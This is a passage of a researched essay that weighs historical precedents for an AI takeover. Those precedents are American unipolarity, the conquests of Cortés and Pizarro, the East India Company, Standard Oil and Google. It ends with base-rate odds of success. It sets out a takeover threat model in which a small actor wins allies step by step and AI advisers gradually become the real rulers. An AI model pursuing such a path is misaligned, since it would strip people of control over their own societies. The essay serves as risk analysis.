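The United States could defeat weak armies almost anywhere. It led the coalition that drove Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991 and overthrew the governments of Afghanistan in 2001 and Iraq in 2003, each within weeks or a few months. But controlling a country afterwards was much harder. The United States spent $2.3 trillion on the war in Afghanistan, and the Taliban returned to power in 2021. It also failed to stop North Korea from testing a nuclear weapon in 2006 or Russia from invading Ukraine in 2022.

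Other countries did not form an alliance against the United States after 1991, or at least not quickly. Layne and Kenneth Waltz had predicted that new great powers would soon rise and end unipolarity, and in 2006 Layne looked back on why this had not yet happened. France and Germany opposed the invasion of Iraq, but this led to little more than a small European defence summit. Brooks and Wohlforth argue that the American lead was so large that balancing against it would have required too much of other countries. Alternatively, other governments may not have expected the United States to conquer them, which would fit the evidence on how states treated the leading sea powers in earlier centuries.

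The two explanations imply different responses to an American attempt to conquer the world. If rivals had failed to unite mainly because opposing the United States was too great a burden, they might have stayed divided even then. The attempt would probably have united them if they had held back because they felt safe.

After 1991, America's rivals might not have needed an alliance to resist it, because Russia inherited most of the Soviet Union's tens of thousands of nuclear warheads and China had a small arsenal of its own. The American economy was much further ahead of its rivals than in 1945, but conquest had become far more dangerous. In 2006, the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press challenged this view, calculating that a surprise American strike could probably destroy all of Russia's long-range nuclear weapons. But their model assumed that Russian forces would get no warning,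 and if a few missiles had survived such a strike, the United States would have lost one or more cities. Even if the calculation was right, a disarming strike would not have given the United States control of Russia, let alone the rest of the world.

### Has unipolarity ended?

Brooks and Wohlforth argued in *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers in the Twenty-First Century* that China was further behind the United States in technology and military power than earlier challengers had been behind the leading states of their time, and that wealth had become harder to turn into military power. In 2023 they still judged the world closer to unipolarity than to any alternative, though the American lead had shrunk. They acknowledged that China could now contest the seas near its coast and that the United States needed its allies to make sanctions work.

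In *The Long Unipolar Moment?*, Shifrinson (2023) replied that the United States was still the strongest country, but that Brooks and Wohlforth's own measures showed unipolarity was over. In *Brooks and Wohlforth Reply*, Brooks and Wohlforth (2023) answered that polarity had always referred to the distribution of resources, and that no other country came close to the United States in resources. Both sides agree that the American lead has narrowed but not disappeared, so their dispute is partly about how large a lead counts as unipolarity.

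The economist Brad DeLong argued in *A Note on the Closing of the Path to Future U.S. Hegemony*, written during Donald Trump's second term, that American hegemony lasted from 1945 to 2020. He blames its end on neglected alliances, unreliable guarantees and damage to American science. He expects several powers to balance one another and doubts that China will take America's place. The essay is a polemic with few measurements, and it is strongest on trust, which a government can lose much faster than it can lose factories or ships.

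DeLong may be right, and so may Brooks and Wohlforth, because hegemony in DeLong's sense depends on whether other countries will follow. Resources are still very unequal. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that the United States accounted for 37 percent of world military spending in 2024 and China for 12 percent. But none of these positions implies that the United States dominates the world today, because a country that cannot be sure of controlling the sea off China's coast can't impose its will on all others together.

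### Lacking the means and declining to use them

The two American cases show why a simple count of failed conquests can mislead. To conquer the world, an actor must have the means and must choose to use them. If "means" includes everything needed for an attempt to succeed, the chance that a leading power ends up ruling the world is

*P*(rule) = *P*(means) × *P*(use, given means).

From the historical count, we can estimate only the chance that a leading power both gets the means to rule the world and uses them. Suppose that one leading power in ten gets the means and one in ten of those would use them. The chance of world rule is then 1 percent per leading power. It is also 1 percent if only one in a hundred gets the means but all of those would use them, so a long run of failures is equally likely in both cases. For an actor that is certain to use the means if it gets them, however, the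 risk is 10 percent in the first case and 1 percent in the second.

The worry about AI takeover is mainly about systems that would want to use a lead like America's in 1945 or 1991. If some past leaders could have ruled the world and declined, we can infer little from their restraint about an AI with different aims. If none of them could have, the record is more reassuring, to the extent that an AI would face the same obstacles.

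The two chances also affect each other. The United States had few bombs in 1947 partly because its government was not planning a war of conquest, so its small arsenal is poor evidence of how strong a more ambitious government could have become. Ambition can also reduce an actor's means, because open threats make rivals arm and unite. Stalin, for example, sped up his bomb programme two weeks after Hiroshima.

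It is even harder to estimate how often leaders who could rule the world choose not to. The best candidate is the United States between 1945 and 1949, but it probably couldn't have ruled the world. If it could have, the record contains one example of restraint, which depended heavily on the views of one president.

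## When have small groups taken over much larger societies?

Small groups have sometimes taken control of far larger societies within a few years. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, Francisco Pizarro entered Peru in 1532 with 168, and each brought down an empire of millions. Both had many local allies, and epidemics weakened both empires. Most similar expeditions failed, and even the successful ones only added territory to a European empire that still had strong rivals.

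These conquests bear on AI takeover because a misaligned AI might start with few resources. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo uses them to answer researchers who thought an AI could take over only if it became stronger than the rest of the world combined. His third case is Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized major ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal. The conquerors had a tiny share of the world's resources, and their technology was better than their opponents' but not overwhelmingly so. They also knew little about the places they invaded and often fought one another.

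| | Cortés | Pizarro | Afonso |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Aztec Empire | Inca Empire | Indian Ocean ports |
| Soldiers at the start | About 500 | 168 | Usually about 1,000 |
| Opposing population | Several million | Perhaps 10 million | Many states, with millions of people in all |
| Local allies | 50,000 to 200,000 at the final siege | Inca factions and subject peoples | Local troops in many battles |
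| Technology | Steel, horses, cannons, ships | Steel, horses, some guns | Better ships, armour and cannons, but some enemies had more guns |
| Disease | Smallpox from 1520 | Epidemic before he arrived | No important role |
| Time taken | 28 months | 1 year to reach the capital, 40 for full control | About 7 years |

The population and army figures are rough, especially for the Americas.

Pizarro owed most of his success to one ambush. An epidemic, probably smallpox, had killed the Inca emperor and his heir in the 1520s, and two of the emperor's other sons then fought a civil war. The winner, Atahualpa, agreed to meet Pizarro and came with thousands of mostly unarmed followers. The Spaniards killed many of them, took Atahualpa hostage and gave orders through him for months. In 1533 they executed him and entered the capital, Cuzco, with the help of Incas who had opposed Atahualpa. Manco Inca,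 whom the Spaniards installed as a puppet emperor, later rebelled and wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements, but he couldn't retake Cuzco.

Kokotajlo doubts that technology alone explains these victories. He doesn't think 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them all his equipment and trained them to use it. He suggests that the conquistadors were also better at strategy and diplomacy because they had more experience of invading unfamiliar societies. In *Predictions/questions about conquistadors?* (Kokotajlo 2020), he checks his views against a long history of the conquests. He notes that Pizarro had interviewed Cortés beforehand, while the Incas had heard nothing about the fall of the Aztecs. He also concludes that horses were the Spaniards' most useful technology, followed by steel armour and steel weapons, and that hand-held guns mattered much less.

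### How Cortés conquered the Aztec Empire

The Aztec Empire was an alliance of three cities that collected tribute from many others. The strongest of the three, Tenochtitlan, stood on an island in a lake and had perhaps 200,000 people. Cortés sailed from Cuba against its governor's wishes and landed in April 1519 near Cempoala, a subject town that resented Aztec rule and where he found his first allies.

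Cortés's weapons mattered most over the next few months, because they kept his small force alive until he found stronger allies. Tlaxcala, an independent state surrounded by Aztec territory, fought him for about two weeks. Steel, horses and crossbows helped the Spaniards hold out against much larger numbers. The Tlaxcalans could probably have destroyed them by fighting on, but chose to ally with them instead.

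In November 1519 Cortés entered Tenochtitlan as a guest, and within a week he took the emperor, Moctezuma, hostage. He then governed through Moctezuma for about half a year, all before smallpox reached the city. This worked less and less well, because Moctezuma lost authority with his own people each time he obeyed the Spaniards.

In the spring of 1520 the governor of Cuba sent around a thousand men under Pánfilo de Narváez to arrest Cortés. Cortés marched to the coast with about 250 men, captured Narváez in a night attack and persuaded his soldiers to change sides with promises of gold. Meanwhile, the Spaniards he had left in Tenochtitlan massacred Aztec nobles at a religious festival, and the city rose against them. Cortés returned with about 1,300 Spaniards, more than twice as many as he had landed with, but they had to fight their way out of the city on the night of 30 June, losing hundreds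 of men and all their cannons. Their horses had been of little use in the streets and on the narrow causeways across the lake.

A week later, a large Aztec army caught the survivors on an open plain at Otumba. Cortés led a cavalry charge that killed the Aztec commander, and the army withdrew. The Spaniards then reached Tlaxcala, whose leaders had to choose between sheltering them and accepting an Aztec offer of peace in return for destroying them. The Tlaxcalans sided with Cortés, but demanded freedom from tribute, the city of Cholula and an equal share of the spoils. If they had decided otherwise, his expedition would almost certainly have ended there.

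Smallpox broke out in Tenochtitlan in October 1520 and lasted about 60 days. It killed the new emperor, Cuitláhuac, after a reign of 80 days. By one estimate, 40 percent of the region's people died within a year. The dead included many Tlaxcalans, among them one of their main leaders. New Aztec emperors normally went to war to show subject cities that disloyalty was dangerous, but Cuitláhuac died before he could do so. Cortés won over one city after another, by force or by promising protection, and even Texcoco, one of the three cities in the ruling alliance, mostly changed sides.

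To take Tenochtitlan, Cortés had to control the lake around it, from which Aztec canoes had attacked his men during their earlier escape from the city. His shipbuilder made the parts for 13 small warships in Tlaxcala, and porters carried them to the lake. In late May 1521 about 1,000 Spaniards and a far larger number of native soldiers began the siege. The defenders won a battle on 30 June and captured dozens of Spaniards, whom they later killed, but the city fell on 13 August.

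### Who did the fighting?

Many historians reject the idea that a few hundred Spaniards conquered Mexico or Peru. In *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography*, Dyck (2024) reviews eight recent books on the conquests and considers it misleading even to ask how so few Spaniards defeated such large empires. One of the historians he reviews, Stefan Rinke, describes the fall of Tenochtitlan as the culmination of a larger war among the peoples of the region, some of whom used the Spaniards for their own ends. Another, Matthew Restall, sees the conquest as in many respects a civil war between native peoples, according to the Publishers Weekly review of his *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*.

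Kokotajlo accepts that the allies did much of the fighting, and puts them at 98 percent of Cortés's army. He sees this as part of how such takeovers work. In a 2020 talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he describes military takeover as a process of persuading people to obey you. A small force doesn't have to beat all its rivals at once, because each victory brings it allies for the next battle, including some of those it defeated.

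On this account, the army that took Tenochtitlan was roughly as large as the Aztecs' own, which had perhaps 80,000 to 300,000 warriors. It is more surprising that the Spaniards, who supplied so few of the soldiers, ended up ruling everyone else. The Tlaxcalans may have underestimated their ally, just as the Greek states did when they asked Rome for help against Macedon. The Aztecs had threatened the Tlaxcalans for generations, and a few hundred foreigners must have looked much less dangerous.

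Historians also dispute how soon the Spaniards were in control. Restall argues that the conquest was still incomplete at the end of the sixteenth century, and for years the Spaniards governed largely through local rulers and existing tribute systems. Kokotajlo replies that a society has been conquered once it loses its last realistic chance to expel the invaders, even if they take much longer to govern it directly. This fits the definition of global dominance used here, but that last chance is hard to date. For example, Manco Inca besieged Cuzco in 1536, three years after the Spaniards had taken it, and came fairly close to winning.

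### Could they have won without disease?

Some readers of the essay, including Matthew Barnett, objected that epidemics were mostly responsible for the conquests. Kokotajlo answered with a rough calculation. If a small force with a modest advantage takes over a society 10,000 times its size after disease has removed 90 percent of that society's strength, it has in effect beaten a society 1,000 times its size, which he still found remarkable. Barnett replied that a society that loses 90 percent of its people loses far more than 90 percent of its strength, because its government and chain of command collapse.

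Neither side's figure fits Mexico in 1521 very well. Native populations fell by roughly 90 percent, but over several generations rather than in the first epidemic. After that epidemic, Tenochtitlan still had an emperor and a large army, and it held out for 11 weeks.

Kokotajlo was 80 percent confident that further reading would convince him Cortés had more than a 10 percent chance of winning without disease. After the reading, he put the chance above 10 percent and possibly above 50, mainly because Cortés had controlled the empire through Moctezuma before the epidemic. But that control soon collapsed, and Cortés retook the capital only after smallpox had struck. By then he also had more allies and a fleet, so we cannot tell how much difference the disease made.

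For this check, Kokotajlo used William Prescott's nineteenth-century history, which Dyck criticises for making a few heroic Spaniards the main actors. Kokotajlo later said he had read three history books in all, and he withdrew his earlier concession that such conquests might need "times of chaos & disruption".

Comparing the Americas with other continents gives some support to Barnett. The political scientist Jason Sharman points out that between about 1500 and 1800 Europeans built large land empires only in the Americas, where he thinks disease was more decisive than military superiority. In Africa and Asia they mostly held small coastal footholds, according to *Challenging the Idea of European Military Prowess in the Age of Expansion*, StrategyPage's review of his book.

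Afonso de Albuquerque took Goa in 1510 and Malacca in 1511 without help from an epidemic, but he was trying to control trade and did not overthrow any of the great land empires. He also failed to take Calicut in 1510 and Aden in 1513, so even his plan for the ports only partly succeeded. EBSCO's *Portuguese Colonial Wars* notes that Portuguese authority often extended no further than the forts. In *Myths of military revolution*, Sharman attributes European expansion before the Industrial Revolution to local allies and, above all, to the Europeans' deference to states they could not defeat.

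Asia and the Americas differed in more than disease. Asian armies had horses, steel and gunpowder, all of which the Aztecs and Incas lacked. Asian rulers had also long dealt with foreign traders and invaders, while the Aztecs and Incas had no experience of Europeans. Afonso's record is therefore weak evidence that a small force with modest advantages could have overthrown a large empire that had no epidemics and knew its enemy's weapons.

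### The society behind the invaders

The conquistadors were small groups, but they came from a much larger society that had trained and armed them. Kokotajlo argues that they won with almost no support from home, since Spain and Portugal never committed more than a fraction of their strength. He acknowledges that Cortés and Pizarro may have needed to claim they represented a great king to get a hearing from local rulers.

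Cortés also received reinforcements beyond his first 500 men. Narváez's army more than doubled his force, and ships kept arriving with soldiers, horses and gunpowder. Francisco de Garay, the governor of Jamaica, unknowingly helped by repeatedly sending ships to support a settlement on Mexico's Pánuco river that no longer existed. Their crews joined Cortés instead. Without colonies to send reinforcements, Cortés could not have replaced his losses, and he would probably have had too few soldiers and horses to try again after his defeat in 1520.

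### How often did such expeditions fail?

A sample of famous conquerors will show a high success rate because failed expeditions are much less famous. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, a later essay on the risks of superintelligence, adds the Norman conquest of England, the Bolshevik seizure of power in Russia and the rise in India of the East India Company, which began as a trading venture. These are useful examples of how a small group can win, but we can't calculate a success rate from a list of winners. *Against most AI risk analogies* argues more generally that people mistake such comparisons for arguments.

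Kokotajlo denies that he picked his cases unfairly. He says Cortés and Pizarro led him to guess that there were similar stories from the same period, and he then found Afonso. He also argues that the conquistadors did not have many failures for each success. But when someone asked about failures after his talk, he guessed that six to twelve parties had wandered the Americas, found little, and died of starvation or something similar. The success rate would then be 14 to 25 percent, counting the two American successes in his essay.

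The table gives a slightly larger sample, made up of well-known expeditions on the American mainland that began between 1519 and 1540.

| Leader | Place and years | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cortés | Aztec Empire, 1519–21 | Conquest |
| Pedro and Jorge de Alvarado | Guatemala, 1523–41 | Conquest after long resistance |
| Pizarro | Inca Empire, 1532–33 | Capture of the capital |
| Jiménez de Quesada | Muisca lands, Colombia, 1536–38 | Conquest |
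| Garay's captains | Pánuco, Mexico, 1519–20 | Settlement destroyed |
| Montejo | Yucatán, 1527–35 | Two failed attempts against the Maya |
| Narváez | Florida, 1527–28 | Four survivors from about 300 men who went inland |
| Welser banking family | Venezuela, 1528–56 | Colony lost |
| Pedro de Alvarado | Northern Inca Empire, 1534–35 | Many deaths in the Andes, then withdrawal |
| Almagro | Chile, 1535–37 | Withdrawal |
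| De Soto | Southeastern North America, 1539–43 | About half the men dead, no conquest |
| Coronado | Southwestern North America, 1540–42 | Withdrawal |

Four of the twelve succeeded. The true success rate may be lower, since small expeditions that vanished early left fewer records. Some cases are also hard to classify. For example, Montejo's son conquered much of Yucatán in the 1540s, and Alvarado gave up in the Andes partly because other Spaniards had arrived first.

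Several of the failures never found a rich empire to attack. Kokotajlo stresses that the two largest empires in the Americas, the Aztec and the Inca, both fell. That could be read as a success rate of two out of two against large empires, but two cases are very few, and they weren't independent because Pizarro was copying Cortés. Both empires may also have been easier to take over because so much depended on an emperor whom the invaders could capture. The Maya had many small states and no single ruler, and their last independent kingdom didn't fall until 1697.

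No comparable list exists for small groups in general. It would have to include every band of rebels, pirates and plotters that tried to seize a large state, and most of them probably failed quickly. One in three is therefore a rough estimate for Spanish expeditions in the Americas, not for small groups in general.

### Why the conquests stopped short of world rule

There has never been a world empire. In the discussion after Kokotajlo's talk, one reader asked why not, if each conquest provides allies and money for the next. Someone replied that nobody has ever owned all the world's money either, although having money makes it easier to get more. Communication gets harder as an empire grows, and its people have less reason to stick together once their enemies are weak and far away.

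Spain gained a great deal from these conquests but did not overcome its rivals. Silver from Mexico and Peru helped pay for its wars in Europe, yet the crown repeatedly defaulted on its debts and never subdued France, England or the Ottoman Empire.

The conquerors did not keep what they had won. Royal officials took over the government of Mexico from Cortés within a few years, and rival Spaniards murdered Pizarro in 1541. The king of Portugal replaced Afonso in 1515. The small groups that carried out the conquests held power only briefly and depended on a distant king, so counting these conquests as lasting takeovers means treating Spain or Portugal as the actor, and neither was so small.

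The cases still show that an actor can begin with less power than the people it hopes to rule and end up ruling them. Cortés never had enough power of his own, but he found people who would fight for him. Kokotajlo imagines a similar AI takeover, in which people with AI advisers defeat people without them and the advisers gradually become the real rulers. The Spanish conquests make the early stages of this scenario more plausible. They are much weaker evidence about the later stages, when the remaining opponents would include the world's strongest states and would have seen what happened to those already defeated.

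## How long do dominant firms escape competition?

Dominant firms have often held most of a market for decades, but none has escaped the power of states. Standard Oil controlled at least 90 percent of American oil refining in 1880 and 64 percent in 1911, when the Supreme Court broke it up. Google has handled about 90 percent of the world's web searches since at least 2010, and American courts have restrained it without splitting it. The English East India Company came closest to being a state, ruling much of India with its own army until Parliament took its territory away in 1858.

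A monopoly is a firm without serious rivals in one market, so it can raise its prices without losing many customers to competitors. But customers may turn to a substitute, such as the bus when the only railway in town gets too expensive. New technology can also make the whole market unimportant. Kodak sold most of the photographic film in the United States for much of the twentieth century, but its dominance in film was worth little once people bought digital cameras, and it filed for bankruptcy in 2012. A monopoly is also subject to the laws of states, so it falls far short of global dominance.

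### Standard Oil before the break-up

John D. Rockefeller and his partners founded Standard Oil in 1870 and bought out most of their competitors within a decade, helped by secret discounts from the railways. Standard's control peaked in 1878, according to *The American Petroleum Industry* (Williamson, Andreano and Menezes, 1966). Nearly all the crude oil for American kerosene then came from Pennsylvania, and Standard had close to a monopoly on the pipelines and tanks that collected it. The book's estimates show how Standard's share changed.

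| Standard Oil's share of | 1880 | 1899 | 1906–11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refining capacity | 90–95% | 82% | 70% in 1906, 64% in 1911 |
| Kerosene sales | 90–95% | 85% | 75% |
| Lubricant sales | 75% or more | 40% | 55% |
| Gasoline sales | not given | 85% | 66% |
| Fuel oil sales | not given | 85% | 31% |

The main cause of the decline was oil in places Standard did not control. American output roughly tripled between 1876 and 1882, largely because of the Bradford field in Pennsylvania, and Standard couldn't build pipelines and tanks fast enough to collect it all. Independent refiners bought the rest. By 1884 Standard's share of refining had fallen to about 75 percent, though it later won some back. When drillers found oil in Ohio and Indiana, Standard moved in quickly and kept most of the business.

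Standard Oil did much worse on the Gulf Coast, where production grew rapidly after 1900. It bought only about 10 percent of the oil there, which left the rest for newcomers such as Gulf Oil and the Texas Company. Williamson and colleagues give three reasons for Standard's limited presence. Texas had brought an antitrust case against its main marketing affiliate in the state, Gulf crude yielded little kerosene, and Standard's managers thought other fields were better investments.

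The second of these reasons hurt Standard more as demand changed. Kerosene for lamps fell from 86 percent of the value of American refined products in 1879 to 27 percent in 1914, when gasoline and fuel oil together made up more than half. Standard had built its monopoly around kerosene and was slow to respond to the change.

Standard's business kept growing even as its share shrank. American refineries produced more than eight times as much in 1909 as they had around 1880, so Standard probably refined five or six times as much oil. It also remained several times larger than any competitor.

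In 1911 the Supreme Court upheld an order that split Standard Oil into 34 companies. Competitors had already reduced its share of refining by 26 to 31 percentage points, but it remained under common management until the court's ruling. The split had a limited effect at first, because the same shareholders owned all the new companies and most of the companies kept to their old territories. The Cato Institute's *Reappraising Standard Oil* notes that the break-up tripled Rockefeller's wealth.

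Competitors therefore did more than courts to reduce Standard's share. But their effects are hard to separate, because the Texas lawsuit helped keep Standard out of the field where its strongest new rivals grew. A change in trade policy also helped. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points out that Royal Dutch Shell entered the American market after the United States repealed a protective tariff in 1909.

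### A company that ruled much of India

Queen Elizabeth I chartered the East India Company in 1600 and gave it a monopoly of English trade with Asia. The charter bound only English subjects, so the company had to compete with Portuguese, Dutch and later French traders. For a century and a half it was mainly a trading business with several fortified ports.

The East India Company became a ruler in Bengal, one of the richest provinces in India. In 1757, at Plassey, about 3,000 company soldiers under Robert Clive faced perhaps 50,000 men under the nawab, Bengal's ruler. Clive had secretly agreed to replace the nawab with Mir Jafar, one of the nawab's own commanders, and Mir Jafar's troops stood aside during the battle. In 1765, after another victory, the Mughal emperor granted the company the right to collect taxes in Bengal and the neighbouring regions. The company used this money to hire more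 Indian soldiers and conquer more land, much as Qin had used each gain to pay for its next campaign.

By the early nineteenth century the East India Company had an army of around 200,000 soldiers, most of them Indian. In 1857 it governed about three fifths of the subcontinent directly, and princes who had accepted its supremacy ruled most of the rest. It directly ruled well over 100 million people, roughly a tenth of humanity and far more than any other firm has ruled.

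The East India Company began to lose its independence from the British state soon after its first great conquest. In 1772 the costs of war and administration, corruption among its staff and a severe famine in Bengal left it unable to pay its debts. It asked the government for a loan, which Parliament granted with conditions, and later laws gradually took away its powers.

| Year | What Parliament did |
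|---|---|
| 1773 | Lent the company £1.4 million, limited its dividends and created the post of governor-general |
| 1784 | Put its political and military affairs under a government board |
| 1813 | Ended its monopoly of trade with India, but not with China |
| 1833 | Ended its commercial business and left it to govern India |
| 1853 | Took away its directors' power to appoint civil servants |
| 1858 | Transferred its territory and army to the Crown |

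Parliament had several holds over the company. The charter came up for renewal about every 20 years, and Parliament could demand concessions each time. The directors lived in London, under English law. The company also needed the British navy to protect its ships, and regular British army regiments fought in its larger wars.

The company sometimes fought back through politics. In 1783 it helped defeat a bill that would have handed its government of India to commissioners named by Parliament, but Parliament passed a milder law the next year. The company's officials in India had more freedom than its directors, because a letter from London took about half a year to arrive. Several governors-general started wars that London had not approved.

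In 1857 much of the company's Bengal army, its largest, rebelled, and the revolt spread across northern India. British forces took more than a year to suppress it. Parliament blamed the company and ended its rule, and the company did not resist by force. It would have had little chance, because its remaining army was thousands of miles from London, many of the soldiers who had just saved British rule belonged to the Crown, and its British officers would hardly have fought their own country for the company's shareholders.

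The East India Company shows that a firm can conquer states. It overthrew or subdued many Indian rulers, some with large and modern armies. But it had the backing of the British state, which took over its conquests in 1858. By then the company had long been closer to a branch of the British government than to an independent firm, so the transfer was less of a defeat than it might seem. Spain likewise took over what Cortés had won, though far more quickly.

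### Google, the courts and AI chatbots

Google's share of web searches has hardly changed in 17 years. MPGone's *Search Engine Market Share Statistics (2010 to 2026)* (2026), which uses data from the analytics firm StatCounter, puts its yearly average between 89.8 and 92.6 percent worldwide. Searchlab's *Search engine market share statistics 2026* (2026) gives 91 percent for October 2026. Search Engine Journal puts the American share lower, at about 84 percent.

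StatCounter measures the visits that search engines send to websites, so it misses searches that end without a click, which were 68 percent of American Google searches in early 2026. It also misses questions people ask a chatbot instead of a search engine. Its figures are a reasonable guide to how Google is doing against Bing, but they would show Google's share near 90 percent even if half of all searching moved to chatbots.

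In August 2024 the federal judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly. Google had paid phone makers, browser developers and wireless carriers to make its search engine the default on their products, often exclusively. Apple alone received an estimated $20 billion in 2022 (Vaheesan 2026, *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*). These deals covered about half of all American searches and denied rivals the user data they needed to improve.

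The payments were not the only reason for Google's success. In his remedies opinion, *United States v. Google LLC* (Mehta 2025), the judge repeated his earlier finding that Google had the best search engine in the industry, and noted that Microsoft had been late to see the importance of mobile phones. Google argued that it already had 80 percent of searches before the period in which it broke the law. No one can know how much of its share Google would have lost without the payments.

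The remedies were fairly mild. Google may no longer make exclusive deals for its search engine, browser or AI app, and must share some of its search data with qualified competitors for six years. But it may keep paying to be the default, and Mehta refused to make it sell its Chrome browser. He thought banning the payments would seriously harm the companies that receive them. Vaheesan, whose employer filed briefs in support of the government, objects that companies as rich as Apple would manage perfectly well without them.

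Google also avoided a break-up in a second case, over its advertising technology. A judge found in April 2025 that it had broken the law there too, but declined in September 2026 to make it sell any part of that business. Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* reports that American authorities failed in all three of their recent attempts to break up large technology companies. The last giant they broke up was the telephone company AT&T, in 1984.

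The search case is on appeal. MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026) reports that the government wants the appeals court to reverse the decision that lets Google keep sharing its advertising revenue with Apple and others. Google wants the court to throw out the monopoly finding. Both sides jointly asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

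AI chatbots helped Google in its antitrust case before they did much harm to its business. No witness at the 2023 trial described them as a near-term threat to search engines. By the remedies hearing in 2025 they were a central topic, and Judge Mehta thought they might change the market, though they were not yet close to replacing search engines. A judge has less reason to break up a monopoly if a new technology may soon weaken it anyway.

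In 2025 there was little evidence of harm to Google. An Apple executive testified that Google searches in Apple's browser had fallen for the first time in 22 years, perhaps because of chatbots. But the AI summaries Google had begun to show above its results had increased American searches by 1.5 to 2 percent.

Google's search business has grown since then. In the third quarter of 2026, its revenue from search and related services rose 12 percent from a year earlier, to $63.35 billion, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Google's chief executive said the number of searches was growing at its fastest rate in five years and the company's chatbot app, Gemini, had reached a billion users.

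But Google does not dominate chatbots as it dominates search. Google estimated in March 2025 that people sent about 1.2 billion queries a day to OpenAI's ChatGPT and 140 million to Gemini. ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users by February 2026. Mehta found that people still rarely used chatbots for searches with a commercial purpose, the kind advertisers pay for. If that changes, Google could lose much of its income while keeping nine tenths of a shrinking search market.

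### How long firms survive and stay on top

Famous monopolies are not typical firms, just as famous conquests are not typical military expeditions. In the United States, about half of new businesses close within five years and about two thirds within ten.

Larger firms disappear too. In *The mortality of companies* (2015), Madeleine Daepp and colleagues studied more than 25,000 companies on American stock markets between 1950 and 2009. They found that about half of any group vanished within roughly ten years, and that old companies were about as likely to vanish as young ones. With a half-life of *h* years, the share of companies that survive for *t* years is

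*S*(*t*) = (1/2)<sup>*t*/*h*</sup>.

If *h* is 10, only about one company in a thousand lasts a century. But companies most often disappeared through mergers and takeovers, so many of those that disappeared did not fail. A buyer may keep the whole business running under another name.

The very largest firms last longer. Richard Foster and Sarah Kaplan compared lists of the 100 largest American companies in 1917 and 1987. By 1987, 61 of the original companies no longer existed separately, and 18 were still in the top 100. At a constant rate of loss, this implies a half-life of about 50 years for remaining a separate company and 28 years for staying in the top 100.

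Leading a single market is a better comparison with being the strongest state in a region, but estimates of how long brands keep the lead depend heavily on the sample. A trade magazine reported in 1983 that 19 of 25 brands that had led their markets in 1923 still did. The marketing researcher Peter Golder later went back to the original 1923 survey, which covered about a hundred kinds of product, and found that only about a quarter of the leaders were still first in 1997. The shorter list had apparently left out many brands that people no longer remembered.

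Golder's result implies a half-life of around 35 years for market leadership. The typical large empire in Taagepera's data stayed above half its maximum size for 130 years. The measures differ, since a firm can lose first place while still growing, but leading firms do seem to lose their position sooner than leading states. Companies are usually easier to start than states, and customers can change suppliers without a war.

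### How leaders can change while concentration rises

Over the past century, the largest American companies as a group have come to hold a larger share of business. *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration* (Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann, 2024) estimates from tax statistics that the largest 1 percent of corporations held 70 percent of all corporate assets in 1931 and 97 percent in 2018. The share held by the largest 0.1 percent rose even more, from 47 to 88 percent. The top 1 percent's share of sales also rose, from 60 percent in 1959 to 80 percent in 2018.

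Concentration rose mostly before the 1970s in manufacturing and mining, and mostly after that in services and in retail and wholesale trade. In a 2021 draft, Kwon and colleagues reported that its rise most closely tracked spending on research and information technology. This would make sense if such spending pays off more for firms that can spread the cost over more sales. Other economists put more weight on weaker antitrust enforcement or low interest rates.

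The top 1 percent of US corporations in 2010 included about 58,000 of 5.8 million, so these figures don't show that any single company is taking over. Smaller groups also gained. In manufacturing, the 100 largest firms' share of assets rose from around 20 percent in 1909 to over 50 percent by the 1970s. But Kwon and colleagues note that studies of only the largest 20 or so firms in the whole economy tend to find weaker trends.

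The figures also can't show whether the same companies stayed on top, because the tax authorities do not publish data on individual firms. Concentration measures how big the largest firms are, so it can rise even when the leader changes. Suppose the three firms in an industry have 40, 35 and 25 percent of sales, and twenty years later the smallest has grown to 60 percent and the old leader has shrunk to 15. Something like this happens when a new technology makes much bigger businesses possible and a newcomer uses it better than the old leader.

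National concentration can rise even while customers get more choice. Suppose ten towns of equal size each have one local bakery, and then three chains replace the bakeries, each with a third of the sales in every town. By Taagepera's formula, the effective number of bakers falls from ten to three in the country but rises from one to three in each town. Some economists have found that local markets in the United States have changed in this way as large firms expanded into more places, though others dispute how common it is.

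### Firms against states

Many more firms than states have been dominant. Hundreds have led a market by a wide margin, some for a generation or more, so dominance of a single market is fairly common. But none has gone on to control the rest of the economy or become strong enough to ignore every government.

Even the largest firms are small compared with the world economy. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had revenue of $127.58 billion in the third quarter of 2026. A full year at that rate would be less than 1 percent of world output, and even that overstates Alphabet's share, because its revenue includes the cost of everything it buys from other firms. Much of its value also depends on governments enforcing its contracts, patents and ownership of buildings. A firm that openly defied those governments could quickly lose these protections.

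Firms have more often won against weak states, usually with the backing of a strong one. Iran nationalised the British-owned Anglo-Iranian Oil Company in 1951. Two years later the United States and Britain helped overthrow Iran's prime minister, and the company returned to Iran. But it got only 40 percent of the new oil consortium, and American companies took another 40 percent in return for their government's help.

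The fact that no firm in this record came to dominate the world is weaker evidence than the number of firms suggests, because nearly all of them wanted profits and had no reason to seek control of a government that already protected their property. The East India Company is the most informative case because it had an army, collected taxes and ruled more people than most states did. It still depended on Britain for ships, officers and legal authority. There is no precedent for a firm that needed none of these from any state, or for one whose output approached that of the rest of the world.

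## What odds do these records give for an AI takeover?

The record of past states suggests that a serious attempt to dominate the world has between a 0.25 percent and about an 8 percent chance of success, depending mostly on how many failed attempts one counts. Other precedents, above all the rise of humans over other animals, point to higher odds for an AI much more capable than people. *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff 2023) combines several kinds of precedent and estimates that advanced AI would control between 5 and 60 percent of the resources people could otherwise use, with a much lower chance of human extinction.

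### From zero successes to a probability

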